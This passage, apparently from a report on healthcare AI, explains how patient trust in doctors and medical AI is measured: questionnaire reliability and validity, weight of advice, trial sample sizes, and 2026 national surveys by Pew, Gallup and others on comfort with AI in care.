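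Alpha therefore rises with the number of statements, even if the added ones are no better than the rest. Five statements with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.77, and twenty with the same average correlation give 0.93. The full Wake Forest scale had an alpha of 0.92 in the comparison by Dugan and colleagues, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53. Five typical statements from it should give about 0.85. The short form reached 0.87, probably because Dugan and colleagues preferred the statements most closely related to the rest. The Trust in Physician Scale had alphas of 0.90 and 0.85 in Anderson and Dedrick's two samples.

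A high alpha shows that the statements measure something in common, but it doesn't show that they measure trust. Ten statements about a doctor's friendliness might well correlate at 0.4, which would also give an alpha of 0.87. A researcher could raise alpha further by asking the same question in ten slightly different ways, but this would make the scale narrower and arguably worse.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Trust cannot be measured directly, so researchers check whether a scale's scores relate to other things as trust should. For example, *Further Validation and Reliability Testing of the Trust in Physician Scale* (Thom, Ribisl and colleagues, 1999) found higher scores among patients who had actively chosen their doctor and among those who had known the doctor longer. Scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with trust in people generally, so the scale does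 not simply measure how trusting a patient is.

### How scores can mislead

Most patients who have a regular doctor trust that doctor, so scores cluster near the maximum. On the original Trust in Physician Scale, 18% of patients got the maximum score. After Thom and colleagues relabelled the ends of the scale "totally agree" and "totally disagree", only 5% did. Scores also depend on how each statement is worded. In *Patient Satisfaction and Trust in Telemedicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 52% of patients strongly agreed that their doctor considered their needs and put them first, but only 17% strongly agreed that whatever their doctor told them must be true. If patients already have the maximum score, a study of an AI tool could detect a fall in their trust but not a rise.

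Surveys of a doctor's current patients miss those who distrusted the doctor and left. In *Switching Doctors* (2001), Safran, Montgomery and colleagues followed insured state employees in Massachusetts for three years, during which a fifth chose to leave their primary care doctor. They estimated that 37.8% of patients with very poor relationships with their doctor (the 5th percentile) left, compared with 12.2% of patients with very good ones (the 95th percentile). Because patients with poor relationships leave more often, average trust among those who remain could rise even if no individual trusted the doctor any more than before. A clinic that introduced AI and surveyed its patients three years later might mistake this rise for an effect of the AI.

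Selection begins even earlier in many studies. Dugan and colleagues excluded people from the national sample if they had no health insurance or had visited a clinician fewer than twice in the past two years, so the sample was unlikely to include people who avoid doctors because they distrust them.

A translated scale doesn't always have the same dimensions as the original. The Wake Forest scale had a single dimension in its American samples, but the Chinese version has separate dimensions for competence and benevolence. *Validation of the Amharic Version of the Full and Short Form* (2026) tested the Trust in Oncologist Scale on 197 women with cervical cancer in Ethiopia and found that neither a one-factor nor a four-factor model fitted the answers. It recommended a five-item version instead. Researchers are still adapting the older scales. For example, *Psychometric properties of the 11-item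 Trust in the Medical Profession scale* (Amirullah, Yahya and Abdul Manan, 2026) tested a Malay version on 376 adults.

Negatively worded statements are a particular problem in these questionnaires. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) used a six-item Wake Forest form that included one such statement, that the doctor did not listen carefully. After reverse-scoring, this item correlated at −0.68 with the rest of the scale, and removing it raised alpha from 0.63 to 0.90. Patients may have overlooked the "not", although a coding error would produce the same pattern. *Examining the relationships between trust in providers and information*, an American study, had a similar problem and dropped all three of its reversed statements. Dropping them fixes alpha, but a patient who agrees with every statement then gets a high trust score.

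The same scale can also be reliable in one group and not in another. *Examining associations between medical fear and perceptions of provider trust* reports an alpha of only 0.52 for the ten Wake Forest statements among college students, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.1 between statements. Perhaps many of the students had no regular doctor to think about. Alpha was 0.94 in *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?*, where people rated a healthcare team in a written scenario. Researchers therefore need to calculate alpha for their own respondents instead of quoting the figure from the scale's original study.

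Two groups with equal trust may answer a statement differently, so a questionnaire needs a further check before it is used to compare groups. Meyer and colleagues looked for statements whose relation to the rest of the scale, or whose typical answer, varied with gender or sexual orientation. They removed several, but kept one that varied in both ways because all four authors who rated the statements thought it essential.

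The most serious doubt about these scales is whether they measure trust or satisfaction. A patient can be satisfied with a prompt, pleasant appointment and still not want that doctor to decide whether she needs surgery. In practice, the two scores tend to rise together, with correlations of 0.62 in Anderson and Dedrick's second sample, 0.73 in Thom and colleagues' and 0.78 among the health plan members whom Dugan and colleagues interviewed. Among those members, trust correlated at least as strongly with satisfaction in the same interview as with trust two months later. Some members' trust may have changed in those two months, but a score like this cannot cleanly separate trust from satisfaction with the doctor.

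### Trust, adherence and staying with a doctor

Thom and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that trust scores add information beyond satisfaction scores. They measured how much 414 patients from 20 primary care practices trusted their doctors, and contacted the patients again six months later. Patients with higher trust at the start were more likely to have stayed with their doctor and to report taking their medication, even after adjustment for their initial satisfaction.

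The evidence on staying with a doctor is fairly strong because it tracks behavior rather than opinion. Safran and colleagues compared the doctors whom patients named in 1996 and 1999, and used state licensing records to exclude changes forced by a doctor's retirement or move. A drop of one standard deviation in the quality of the relationship raised the odds of leaving by 59%. However, their measure of quality combined trust with communication, kindness and the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Each of these predicted leaving about equally well, so the study does not show that trust in particular kept patients with their doctors.

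The main source on how trust relates to health outcomes is *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 47 observational studies with 34,817 participants, mostly in North America. Each study used an established trust questionnaire, and 24 used the Trust in Physician Scale.

| Outcome | Studies | Patients | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
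|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 47 | 34,817 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Objective, such as blood pressure | 15 | 7,867 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.03 |
| Rated by an observer | 2 | 706 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.36 |
| All self-rated outcomes | 42 | 30,943 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Self-rated: satisfaction | 15 | 5,141 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Self-rated: quality of life | 5 | 1,816 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
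| Self-rated: health behaviour | 21 | 26,642 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Self-rated: symptoms | 13 | 4,285 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |

The overall correlation of 0.24 comes in large part from satisfaction, which is hard to distinguish from trust on these scales. Patients who trust their doctors also report slightly healthier behaviour and fewer symptoms, but on average their blood tests and blood pressure are no better. Individual studies vary, with one finding better blood sugar control among trusting patients with diabetes and another finding no link between trust and blood pressure. The averages may be too high, because Birkhäuer and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, and correlations tended to be lower in the better studies.

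Single studies of adherence can show stronger results. Among 135 Lebanese patients using insulin, Halepian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between trust, measured with the Trust in Physician Scale, and taking insulin as prescribed. But the patients reported their own adherence, and one of the scale's eleven statements says that the patient always tries to follow the doctor's advice. Anyone who agrees with that statement is likely to report good adherence as well, so part of the correlation comes from overlap between the two measures. The same problem affects any study that compares this scale with self-reported adherence.

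### Why the direction of cause is uncertain

Surveys can show a link between trusting a doctor and taking prescribed medicine even when trust had no influence on whether patients took it. Suppose two patients start the same blood pressure tablet. One feels fine and keeps taking it. The other develops a cough, stops the tablet and thinks less of the doctor who prescribed it. A survey the following month would show more trust in the patient who is still taking the tablet. A third factor could also produce the link. A doctor who explains things clearly may earn trust and, separately, help patients take their tablets correctly. Depression can make people both less trusting and less likely to look after themselves.

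Measuring trust first, as Thom and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the later outcome caused the trust, but earlier experiences or a third factor could still explain the relationship. Only four of the 47 studies in the meta-analysis clearly measured trust before the outcome. Their average correlation was 0.23, about the same as for all the studies, but the confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.45, so these four studies are also compatible with no relationship.

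Researchers cannot randomly assign people to trust their doctors. They can randomly assign doctors to training that might increase trust, but the training may improve patients' health in some other way, such as through clearer instructions. Such trials are also scarce. *Meeting the challenges of the 21st century* (2024) describes research on trust as dominated by one-off surveys and interviews, with only a handful of studies that tested an intervention.

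Even so, the correlation for health behaviour gives a rough idea of how much a loss of trust could matter. In the earlier invented example, 70% of patients followed their doctor's advice, and the benefit of a more accurate AI tool disappeared if only about 64% did. If patients are split evenly into a more trusting and a less trusting half, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 76% of the more trusting half follow advice, compared with 64% of the less trusting half. So even if trust caused the whole difference, the tool's benefit would disappear only if the tool made every patient behave like the less trusting half. The true effect could be smaller, because trust may not cause all of the difference, or larger, because imprecise questionnaires weaken correlations. The 0.14 figure also covers behaviour other than following a doctor's advice, such as attending screening.

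## Measuring trust when AI is part of the care

Questionnaires about a patient's own doctor have a clear subject, but the question "Do you trust AI in healthcare?" is ambiguous. A patient who answers no may doubt the software, its maker, the doctor or the hospital, and one who answers yes may be thinking only of her doctor.

Longer questionnaires can have the same fault. The survey in *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* had 25 statements but did not ask about any particular use of AI, so one respondent could have been thinking of an X-ray program and another of a chatbot. It also defined trust as willingness to rely on AI that clinicians supervise and answer for. A patient could therefore score highly mainly because she trusts the clinicians.

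### Separate questions about the doctor, tool, company and hospital

*Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, a review of research on health chatbots, recommends separating trust in the provider from trust in the technology. Researchers can go further. For the heart failure program in the earlier example, a survey could include statements like these:

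| Subject | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Doctor | My doctor would notice if the program's estimate were wrong. |
| Tool | The program estimates the risk of heart failure accurately. |
| Developer | The company that made the program would report a dangerous fault. |
| Hospital | The hospital tested the program properly before using it. |
| Doctor and tool together | I trust the decisions my doctor makes with the program's help. |

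The breathless woman might disagree with the statement about the tool and still accept the blood test, because she expects her doctor to catch errors. She also needs a "don't know" option, because she had never heard of the program and a forced answer about its accuracy would mostly reflect her view of computers or hospitals.

Answers are easier to compare if the wording stays the same and only the subject changes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants rated a human advisor, an AI assistant and the two as a team on statements such as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor." *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) used the same method with a medical technician. Each set of three statements had an alpha of about 0.95, which implies an average correlation of 0.85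 or more between statements. People therefore answered all three almost identically, and one statement might have worked nearly as well. The alphas do not show whether people distinguished the technician from the AI. To find out, a researcher has to correlate the ratings of the two.

Some studies compare trust in doctors with trust in AI by subtracting one rating from the other. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*, men with prostate cancer rated their trust in radiologists and in AI trained to read MRI scans, each from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the difference. The study did the same for pathologists and AI trained to read biopsies. Each of these pairs matches a doctor with AI that does similar work, but a third pair matches urologists with "AI in healthcare", which covers every kind of medical AI.

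A patient who gives ratings of 10 and 8 has the same two-point difference as one who gives 5 and 3, but the second patient may be much closer to refusing care. The difference is also less reliable than either rating. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the two correlate at 0.6, because trusting people rate everything highly. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share but leaves the noise in both, so the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.75.

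Researchers can also separate the objects of trust without asking people about them. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, described medical AI to 3,000 American adults and varied its performance, approval by the Food and Drug Administration, certification and whether a clinician was present. If people choose a tool more often when it is approved and nothing else differs, they evidently give weight to the regulator's judgment. This method works even for people who could not have explained their choices, but the choices are hypothetical.

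### Scales of trust in AI

The Trust in Automation Scale is the most widely used questionnaire on trust in machines. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Seven graduate students in linguistics or English first judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. Another 120 people from the university rated the remaining words, and 30 more compared the most relevant ones in pairs. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group, so that "lie", "cheat" and "betray" became "The system is deceptive." They called the resulting 12 statements a proposed scale and published a journal version in 2000. According to an expert review, HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), it is unclear whether they ever tested the finished statements.

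Some of the statements are about performance, such as whether the system is reliable. Others are about something closer to character, such as whether it has integrity or behaves in an underhanded way. Jian's participants apparently found such terms suitable for machines, since they put loyalty and honour among the five words most related to trust in automated systems. More recent questionnaires can be more explicit. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes the statement "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being." A patient who agrees may believe that software has goodwill, or may only mean that well-meaning people designed it.

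McGrath, Lack and colleagues carried out some of the missing tests in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). They had 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, which had performed well or badly. Among the 90 who read about the medical app, trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, so the scale responds to reliability. Scores also strongly predicted whether people intended to follow the app's recommendations, although nobody used it. How much people generally trusted others was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with their trust in the app.

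McGrath and colleagues also made a short form with three statements: the user is confident in the AI, the AI is reliable, and the user can trust it. None of these is about integrity, so the short form mostly measures confidence in performance, which is closer to reliance than to trust in a doctor. They validated it only with the phone-plan assistant. *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, has since applied it to health decisions, and sensibly used a different questionnaire for the patient's relationship with the doctor. Both forms may also overstate trust in the software, since *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* found that the original scale skews answers towards the positive.

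TrAAIT is a 20-item questionnaire that measures clinicians' trust in an AI tool they already use. Its developers built it with 93 doctors, nurses and other clinicians who used an AI communication app, then tested it on 73 clinicians at a cancer centre who wrote notes with AI speech recognition. Trust explained 56% of the variation in their willingness to use the tool. Because the clinicians reported both in the same survey, those who already liked the tool may have answered every question favourably. TrAAIT is useful for studying whether clinicians adopt AI tools, but it does not measure anything about patients.

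Scales for patients are newer. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale meant to measure trust in one piece of advice rather than in technology generally. GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate statements, which automated checks and ten experts narrowed to ten. Five are about trust, such as feeling comfortable following the advice, and five are about distrust, such as thinking it could pose health risks.

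To test the scale, Kopka and colleagues gave 385 British adults a description of somebody's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days or wait. The participants then read advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the scale. Among the 146 whose first choice had differed from the advice, trust scores on the new scale correlated at 0.35 with switching to the advice, compared with 0.24 for scores on the Trust in Automation Scale. The confidence intervals, 0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39, overlap a good deal, so the new scale's advantage is uncertain. Participants also rated their trust after making their final choice, so those who had just switched may have reported more trust to seem consistent.

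*Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* proposes a scale for patients who have heard from both a doctor and a chatbot. It would measure four things: whether the two seemed to agree, how competent the AI seemed, how benevolent it seemed, and how much the patient trusts the doctor, as a point of comparison. When the doctor and chatbot disagree, a patient might lose trust in the chatbot, the doctor or both, and the scale could help show which.

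### How many studies use a validated scale

*Artificial Intelligence Attitude Measurement Instruments in Healthcare* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent systematic review of these measures. Hu and colleagues found 30 studies of 17 questionnaires on attitudes to AI in health care, including trust. Most of the questionnaires had good internal consistency, but there was little evidence that the questions covered the right content, worked across cultures or agreed with an external criterion. Hu and colleagues graded the questionnaires but did not count how many trust studies used a validated one.

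The nearest count of how many studies use validated tools to measure trust comes from research on robots. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 20.6% of the studies it reviewed used validated tools and 26.5% used questions written for that study. The proportions could differ in health care, but improvised questions are common there too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many, including "Do you trust in AI?" *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening* used its own questions about autism screening, which were piloted with two professionals but not formally validated.

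Studies also differ in what they measure as trust. Of the 40 studies of AI in health care that Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear definition in 13 of 45 studies, even though they had selected studies with questionnaires of more than one item. Two scores labelled "trust in AI" may therefore have little in common, so readers have to check the questions used before comparing results.

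### What patients do

Measuring behaviour avoids some of these problems, because booking a doctor or refusing a recording has consequences. But every behaviour also has causes other than trust.

| Behaviour | How to record it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a doctor | Offer appointments with doctors who do and do not use AI, and count bookings | Patients may choose the earlier appointment or the nearer clinic |
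| Opting out | Count patients who refuse an AI scribe | Some do not know they can refuse, or fear offending the doctor |
| Following advice | Check whether patients collect tablets or attend tests | Cost and side effects stop people who trust the advice, and fear makes others follow advice they doubt |
| Seeking a second opinion | Look for visits to another doctor in insurance records | Some patients always ask twice, and consultations with a chatbot leave no record |
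| Withholding information | Compare what patients tell the doctor with their answers to a confidential questionnaire | Shame can have the same effect as distrust |

Behaviour also doesn't show whom or what a patient trusts. A patient who refuses an AI scribe may distrust the software, the company that stores the audio, or a doctor who seemed evasive about it. A short question afterwards about why they refused would help to distinguish these reasons.

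When advice is a number, researchers can calculate how far it moved somebody's judgement. The measure is called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the breathless woman first puts her risk of heart failure at 10%, then revises it to 18% after seeing the program's estimate of 30%. The weight of advice is (18 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.4, so she has moved two-fifths of the way towards the program's figure. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted the program's estimate.

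The formula divides by zero when a person's first estimate already matches the advice, and it can produce extreme values when the two are close. If the woman had started at 28% and finished at 34%, her weight of advice would be 3. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which everyone moves halfway has the same average, 0.5, as a group in which half ignore the advice and half adopt it.

A high weight of advice does not show which source people trusted, or even that trust was involved, since they may change an estimate just because they had time to think. A better experiment would give one group a second try with no advice, another the figure of 30% from a program, and a third the same figure from a doctor. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the source matters. Many clinical decisions are not numerical. For these, researchers can record whether people change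 their choice, as Kopka and colleagues did.

### Why a higher score is not always better

Most of these measures treat more trust as better, but a tool that makes mistakes needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches its reliability. McGrath and colleagues explain that people misuse a system when they trust it too much and neglect a good one when they trust it too little. Kopka and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who followed its advice on eating less salt and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning. A trust scale given just before he fell ill might have counted his high trust as a good result.

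Suppose a tool advises 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If patients follow 90% of its advice, whether or not it is right, 72 act on right advice and 18 on wrong advice. Suppose a clearer explanation then helps patients notice when the advice does not fit their case, so that they follow 85% of the right advice (68 patients) and 25% of the wrong advice (5 patients). Patients follow the tool less often, and their trust scores would probably fall, but 13 fewer act on wrong advice and 4 fewer act on right advice. The explanation does more harm than good only if missing right advice is more than about three times as harmful as following wrong advice.

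A study that reports only how often patients followed the tool would count this improvement as a loss of trust. Researchers need to know when the tool was wrong, and to report separately how often patients followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. They can also compare people's beliefs about a tool with its record. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compared lay people's trust in a skin cancer program, and their estimates of its accuracy, with its measured performance. However, a patient can know that a program is right 80% of the time without knowing whether it is right about her.

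Patients usually rely on a doctor to judge whether an AI program's output is right. If the doctor catches nearly all of the program's mistakes, strong trust in the doctor's decision is well calibrated even if the program is mediocre. A clinic should therefore measure the accuracy of the final decision as well as that of the software.

### A sound study in a clinic

Suppose a group of clinics wants to know whether telling patients about the heart failure program lowers trust in their doctors. Before the visit, patients fill in a questionnaire about their doctor, such as the five-item Wake Forest form. The questionnaire should not mention AI, because asking about the program would disclose it. The clinics then randomly assign either patients or doctors to disclosure or usual care. After the visit, patients fill in the form again, then answer separate questions about the program and the hospital.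 Some months later, researchers check records to see who had the recommended test and who changed doctors.

Clinics that must tell patients about a tool, as NHS clinics must with AI scribes, cannot use it on a control group without telling them. They could compare two ways of telling patients, or randomise the use of the tool and tell everyone who receives it. The second design does not isolate the effect of telling patients, because the tool itself may change the length of the visit or the quality of the advice.

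Researchers usually express the result as a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, scores for the good and bad medical apps differed by two points with a standard deviation of just over one, so d was 1.9. Disclosure in a real clinic would probably have a much smaller effect, because patients already know their doctor and nobody is telling them that the software failed. A d of 0.2, which is conventionally considered small, would be about 0.6 points on the five-item form, which is scored from 5 to 25 and had a standard deviation of 3.1 in the national sample. That is equivalent to six in ten patients lowering one answer by one step.

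The number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. Detecting d = 0.2 takes 392 patients per arm, and detecting d = 0.1 takes four times as many. With only 50 patients per arm, the estimate of d would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either side, so a study that found no difference could still have missed a fall of that size.

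These figures assume that each patient's score is independent of the others. If the clinics randomise doctors, this is no longer true, because patients of the same doctor tend to give similar scores. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between doctors. With m patients per doctor, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

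With 20 patients per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 764 patients per arm, or 39 doctors. Recruiting more patients from each doctor is an inefficient way to reduce the number of doctors needed. With 100 patients per doctor, each arm would still need 24 doctors and more than 2,300 patients.

Randomising individual patients avoids this increase, but the same doctor then has to disclose AI use to one patient and not to the next, and may mix them up. Adjusting for the baseline score reduces the number of patients needed in either design. If scores before and after the visit correlate at 0.71, as they did over two months for the five-item form, the adjustment leaves about half of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.71²). In a trial that randomises individual patients, this cuts the number needed from 392 to roughly 200 per arm.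 The reduction is harder to predict when doctors are randomised.

Measuring behaviour can require far larger samples. If trust affected leaving as strongly as the quality of the relationship did in the Massachusetts study of people who left their doctors, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in trust would raise the share who leave over three years from 20% to about 21.5%. A trial would need more than 10,000 patients per arm to detect that difference. A clinic is more likely to learn something from a behaviour closer to the visit, such as attendance for the recommended blood test. Detecting a fall in attendance from 90% to 85% would take about 680 patients per arm, before any allowance for clustering.

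## Surveys of patients, the public and clinicians

A trial in a few clinics could show how disclosure affects trust there, but not how many people across a country are willing to have AI in their care. Several organisations asked national samples versions of that question in 2026. The share of Americans who were comfortable ranged from about a quarter to more than half, and much of that variation comes from how the questions were worded. Most of these surveys measured acceptance rather than trust, and few respondents had knowingly received care that involved AI.

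### Comfort with AI in one's own care

Pew Research Center's survey is the most detailed. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew questioned 3,488 American adults from a panel it recruits by mail from randomly selected addresses. It published the results in two parts, in August and October. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), the October part, reports that 60% of adults would feel uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, 30% would feel comfortable, and 10% were not sure.

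Women were more often uncomfortable than men (65% against 54%), and adults under 30 were the most uncomfortable age group, at 68%, according to the report's *Appendix* (2026). The gap by income was larger. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a news summary, reports that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Richer people may know more about AI, or may be surer of getting a second opinion if the software is wrong, but the percentages don't show which explanation is right.

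Pew also asked how AI would affect health care in general. The rows do not add up to 100% because respondents could also say they expected no difference or were unsure.

| Expected effect of AI on | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 37% | 36% |
| Access to care | 31% | 20% |
| Costs | 19% | 26% |
| Relationship between patients and doctors | 10% | 47% |
| Privacy of health information | 8% | 51% |

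*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that Americans are evenly split on whether AI will make patients healthier, but nearly five times as many expect it to harm the patient-doctor relationship as to help it. Few patients share Topol's hope that AI will give doctors more time for them.

The answer about relationships does not measure trust. Someone who expects AI to make relationships worse might be thinking of colder conversations, shorter appointments or fewer appointments with a person. The question is also about patients and doctors in general. Hall and colleagues found that people trust their own doctor much more than doctors in general, so a respondent could expect AI to damage other people's relationships with their doctors and still expect to trust her own doctor as much as before.

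### Which tasks, and who checks the result

Pew asked about eight tasks, and respondents could choose AI working on its own, AI with a final human review, or no AI for each. Translating for a patient was the most acceptable task. 52% of adults were open to it with human review and another 26% without it, while 12% wanted no AI. Solid majorities also accepted AI for scheduling. About half or more were open to AI that analyses or explains scans and laboratory results if a human reviews its work. Few wanted AI to make diagnoses on its own. Deciding insurance claims was the least acceptable, with 46% wanting no AI and only 5% willing to let AI decide alone.

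Yam and colleagues explain the pattern by what is at stake. Arrow's account suggests a related explanation, that it depends on whether patients can spot a mistake. Anyone can see that an appointment is on the wrong day, but few patients can tell that a diagnosis is wrong. Translation fits neither explanation well, because a mistranslated dose can be dangerous and a patient who needs a translator would struggle to notice the error. Perhaps most respondents, who answered in English or Spanish, did not imagine needing the translation themselves.

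An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so a patient has reason to doubt its motives however accurate its software is. In the same survey, at least half of adults had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in health care. They may object less to the software than to the company using it. If so, the problem is low institutional trust, which better software would not fix.

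### Why Gallup found more comfort than Pew

In November 2026 Gallup published a result that seems to contradict Pew's. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of American adults would be comfortable with AI deciding on diagnoses and treatments, as long as a clinician could check and overrule its decisions.

In Pew's question a doctor uses AI, while in Gallup's the AI makes the decision. More people were comfortable with Gallup's version even though it gives AI the larger role, probably because it mentions a safeguard. Pew's question leaves out how the doctor uses AI, so some respondents may picture a doctor who just passes on a diagnosis from a screen. A person who objects to that, but not to AI under supervision, would answer "uncomfortable" to Pew and "comfortable" to Gallup.

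If both surveys describe the same public, more than 10% of adults must be comfortable with Gallup's version but uncomfortable with Pew's. More than 50% are comfortable with Gallup's version, while only 40% told Pew they were comfortable (30%) or not sure (10%), so the rest must come from those who told Pew they were uncomfortable. The true share could be much larger than 10%.

Pew's respondents show the same pattern. 60% were uncomfortable with AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, but about half or more were open to AI analysing scans with human review. These shares add up to about 110% or more, so at least about one respondent in ten must have given both answers.

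Other surveys used different wording and got different results. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a nationally weighted survey of American adults, led by Stanford researchers from the ARISE network, in which about a quarter were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI. In January 2026, the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center asked 1,007 adults whether they were open to AI as part of their care, and 42% were (Lindell, *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*). The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 British adults online in March 2026 for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026).

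| Survey | What the question was about | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford ARISE, US | Healthcare providers using AI | About 25% |
| Pew, US | Your doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% |
| King's College London, UK | The NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions | 37% |
| Ohio State, US | AI as part of your healthcare | 42% |
| Gallup, US | AI making clinical decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over 50% |

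The answers a survey offers also affect its results. The ARISE survey allowed a neutral answer, which nearly a third of respondents gave, and a little over 40% were uncomfortable. In Pew's survey, which had no neutral answer, 60% were uncomfortable. Some of them would probably have chosen a neutral answer given the option, so "uncomfortable" does not necessarily mean a firm refusal. In the ARISE sample, 44% were neutral on whether doctors should use AI for second opinions. Handler and colleagues think good or bad experiences could still persuade many of these people. Some of them may not have known what sort of AI the question meant.

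Gallup's result fits the claim that trust confines AI to work under a doctor, but people can want a human check without fully trusting the doctor who makes it. King's College London asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI tool disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Only 7% of respondents would follow the AI on the grounds that it might be more accurate, while 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case before anyone made a decision. If trust in the doctor settled the matter, most respondents would have sided with the first doctor. Many people seem to want an extra check whether the diagnosis comes from a doctor or an AI.

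Gallup's condition also only requires that a clinician be able to override the AI, so a doctor who approves every recommendation after a glance would satisfy it. Respondents presumably assumed that the clinician would check the recommendations properly, and they might report less comfort if they were told how often clinicians overrule such software.

### Whether acceptance is rising or falling

Polls also show different trends. In Ohio State's polls, the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and the share who thought AI could make health care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. If the 2024 sample was about as large as the 2026 one, the margin of error on a change between them is four or five points, so a ten-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Gallup, by contrast, found that patients were growing more comfortable with AI that makes diagnosis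 or treatment decisions.

Pew's figures are consistent with either a fall in comfort with AI in health care or no change. In 2022, Pew surveyed 11,004 adults and found 60% uncomfortable and 39% comfortable with a provider who relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis, as IT-Online reported. In 2026, 60% were again uncomfortable, but 30% were comfortable and 10% chose "not sure". The 2022 answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody unsure. If Pew added the "not sure" option after 2022, and the people who chose it would otherwise have said they were comfortable, opinion may not have changed.

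Expectations about AI's effect on patients' health were also stable overall, but only because groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting AI to lead to worse health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by eight points to 42%. The share expecting worse health rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults.

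Changes in what people understand by "AI" could explain some of the disagreement. When Ohio State asked about AI in health care in 2024, a respondent might have thought of software that reads scans, and two years later of a chatbot. Gallup's question is less open to this problem because it specifies the task and the safeguard.

### The wish to be told and to have a say

Americans agree much more about disclosure than about the use of AI. In the August part of Pew's survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care, and only 7% thought it not too important or not at all important (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

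Pew also asked half the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider or their office should tell them about AI in each of six tasks.

| Task | Should tell me | Need not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
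| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

The demand for disclosure is partly separate from disapproval of AI. Most people accept AI for scheduling, but most also want to know about it. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to be told about AI in diagnosis, scans and lab results, although Black and Hispanic adults had become more pessimistic about its effects since 2022.

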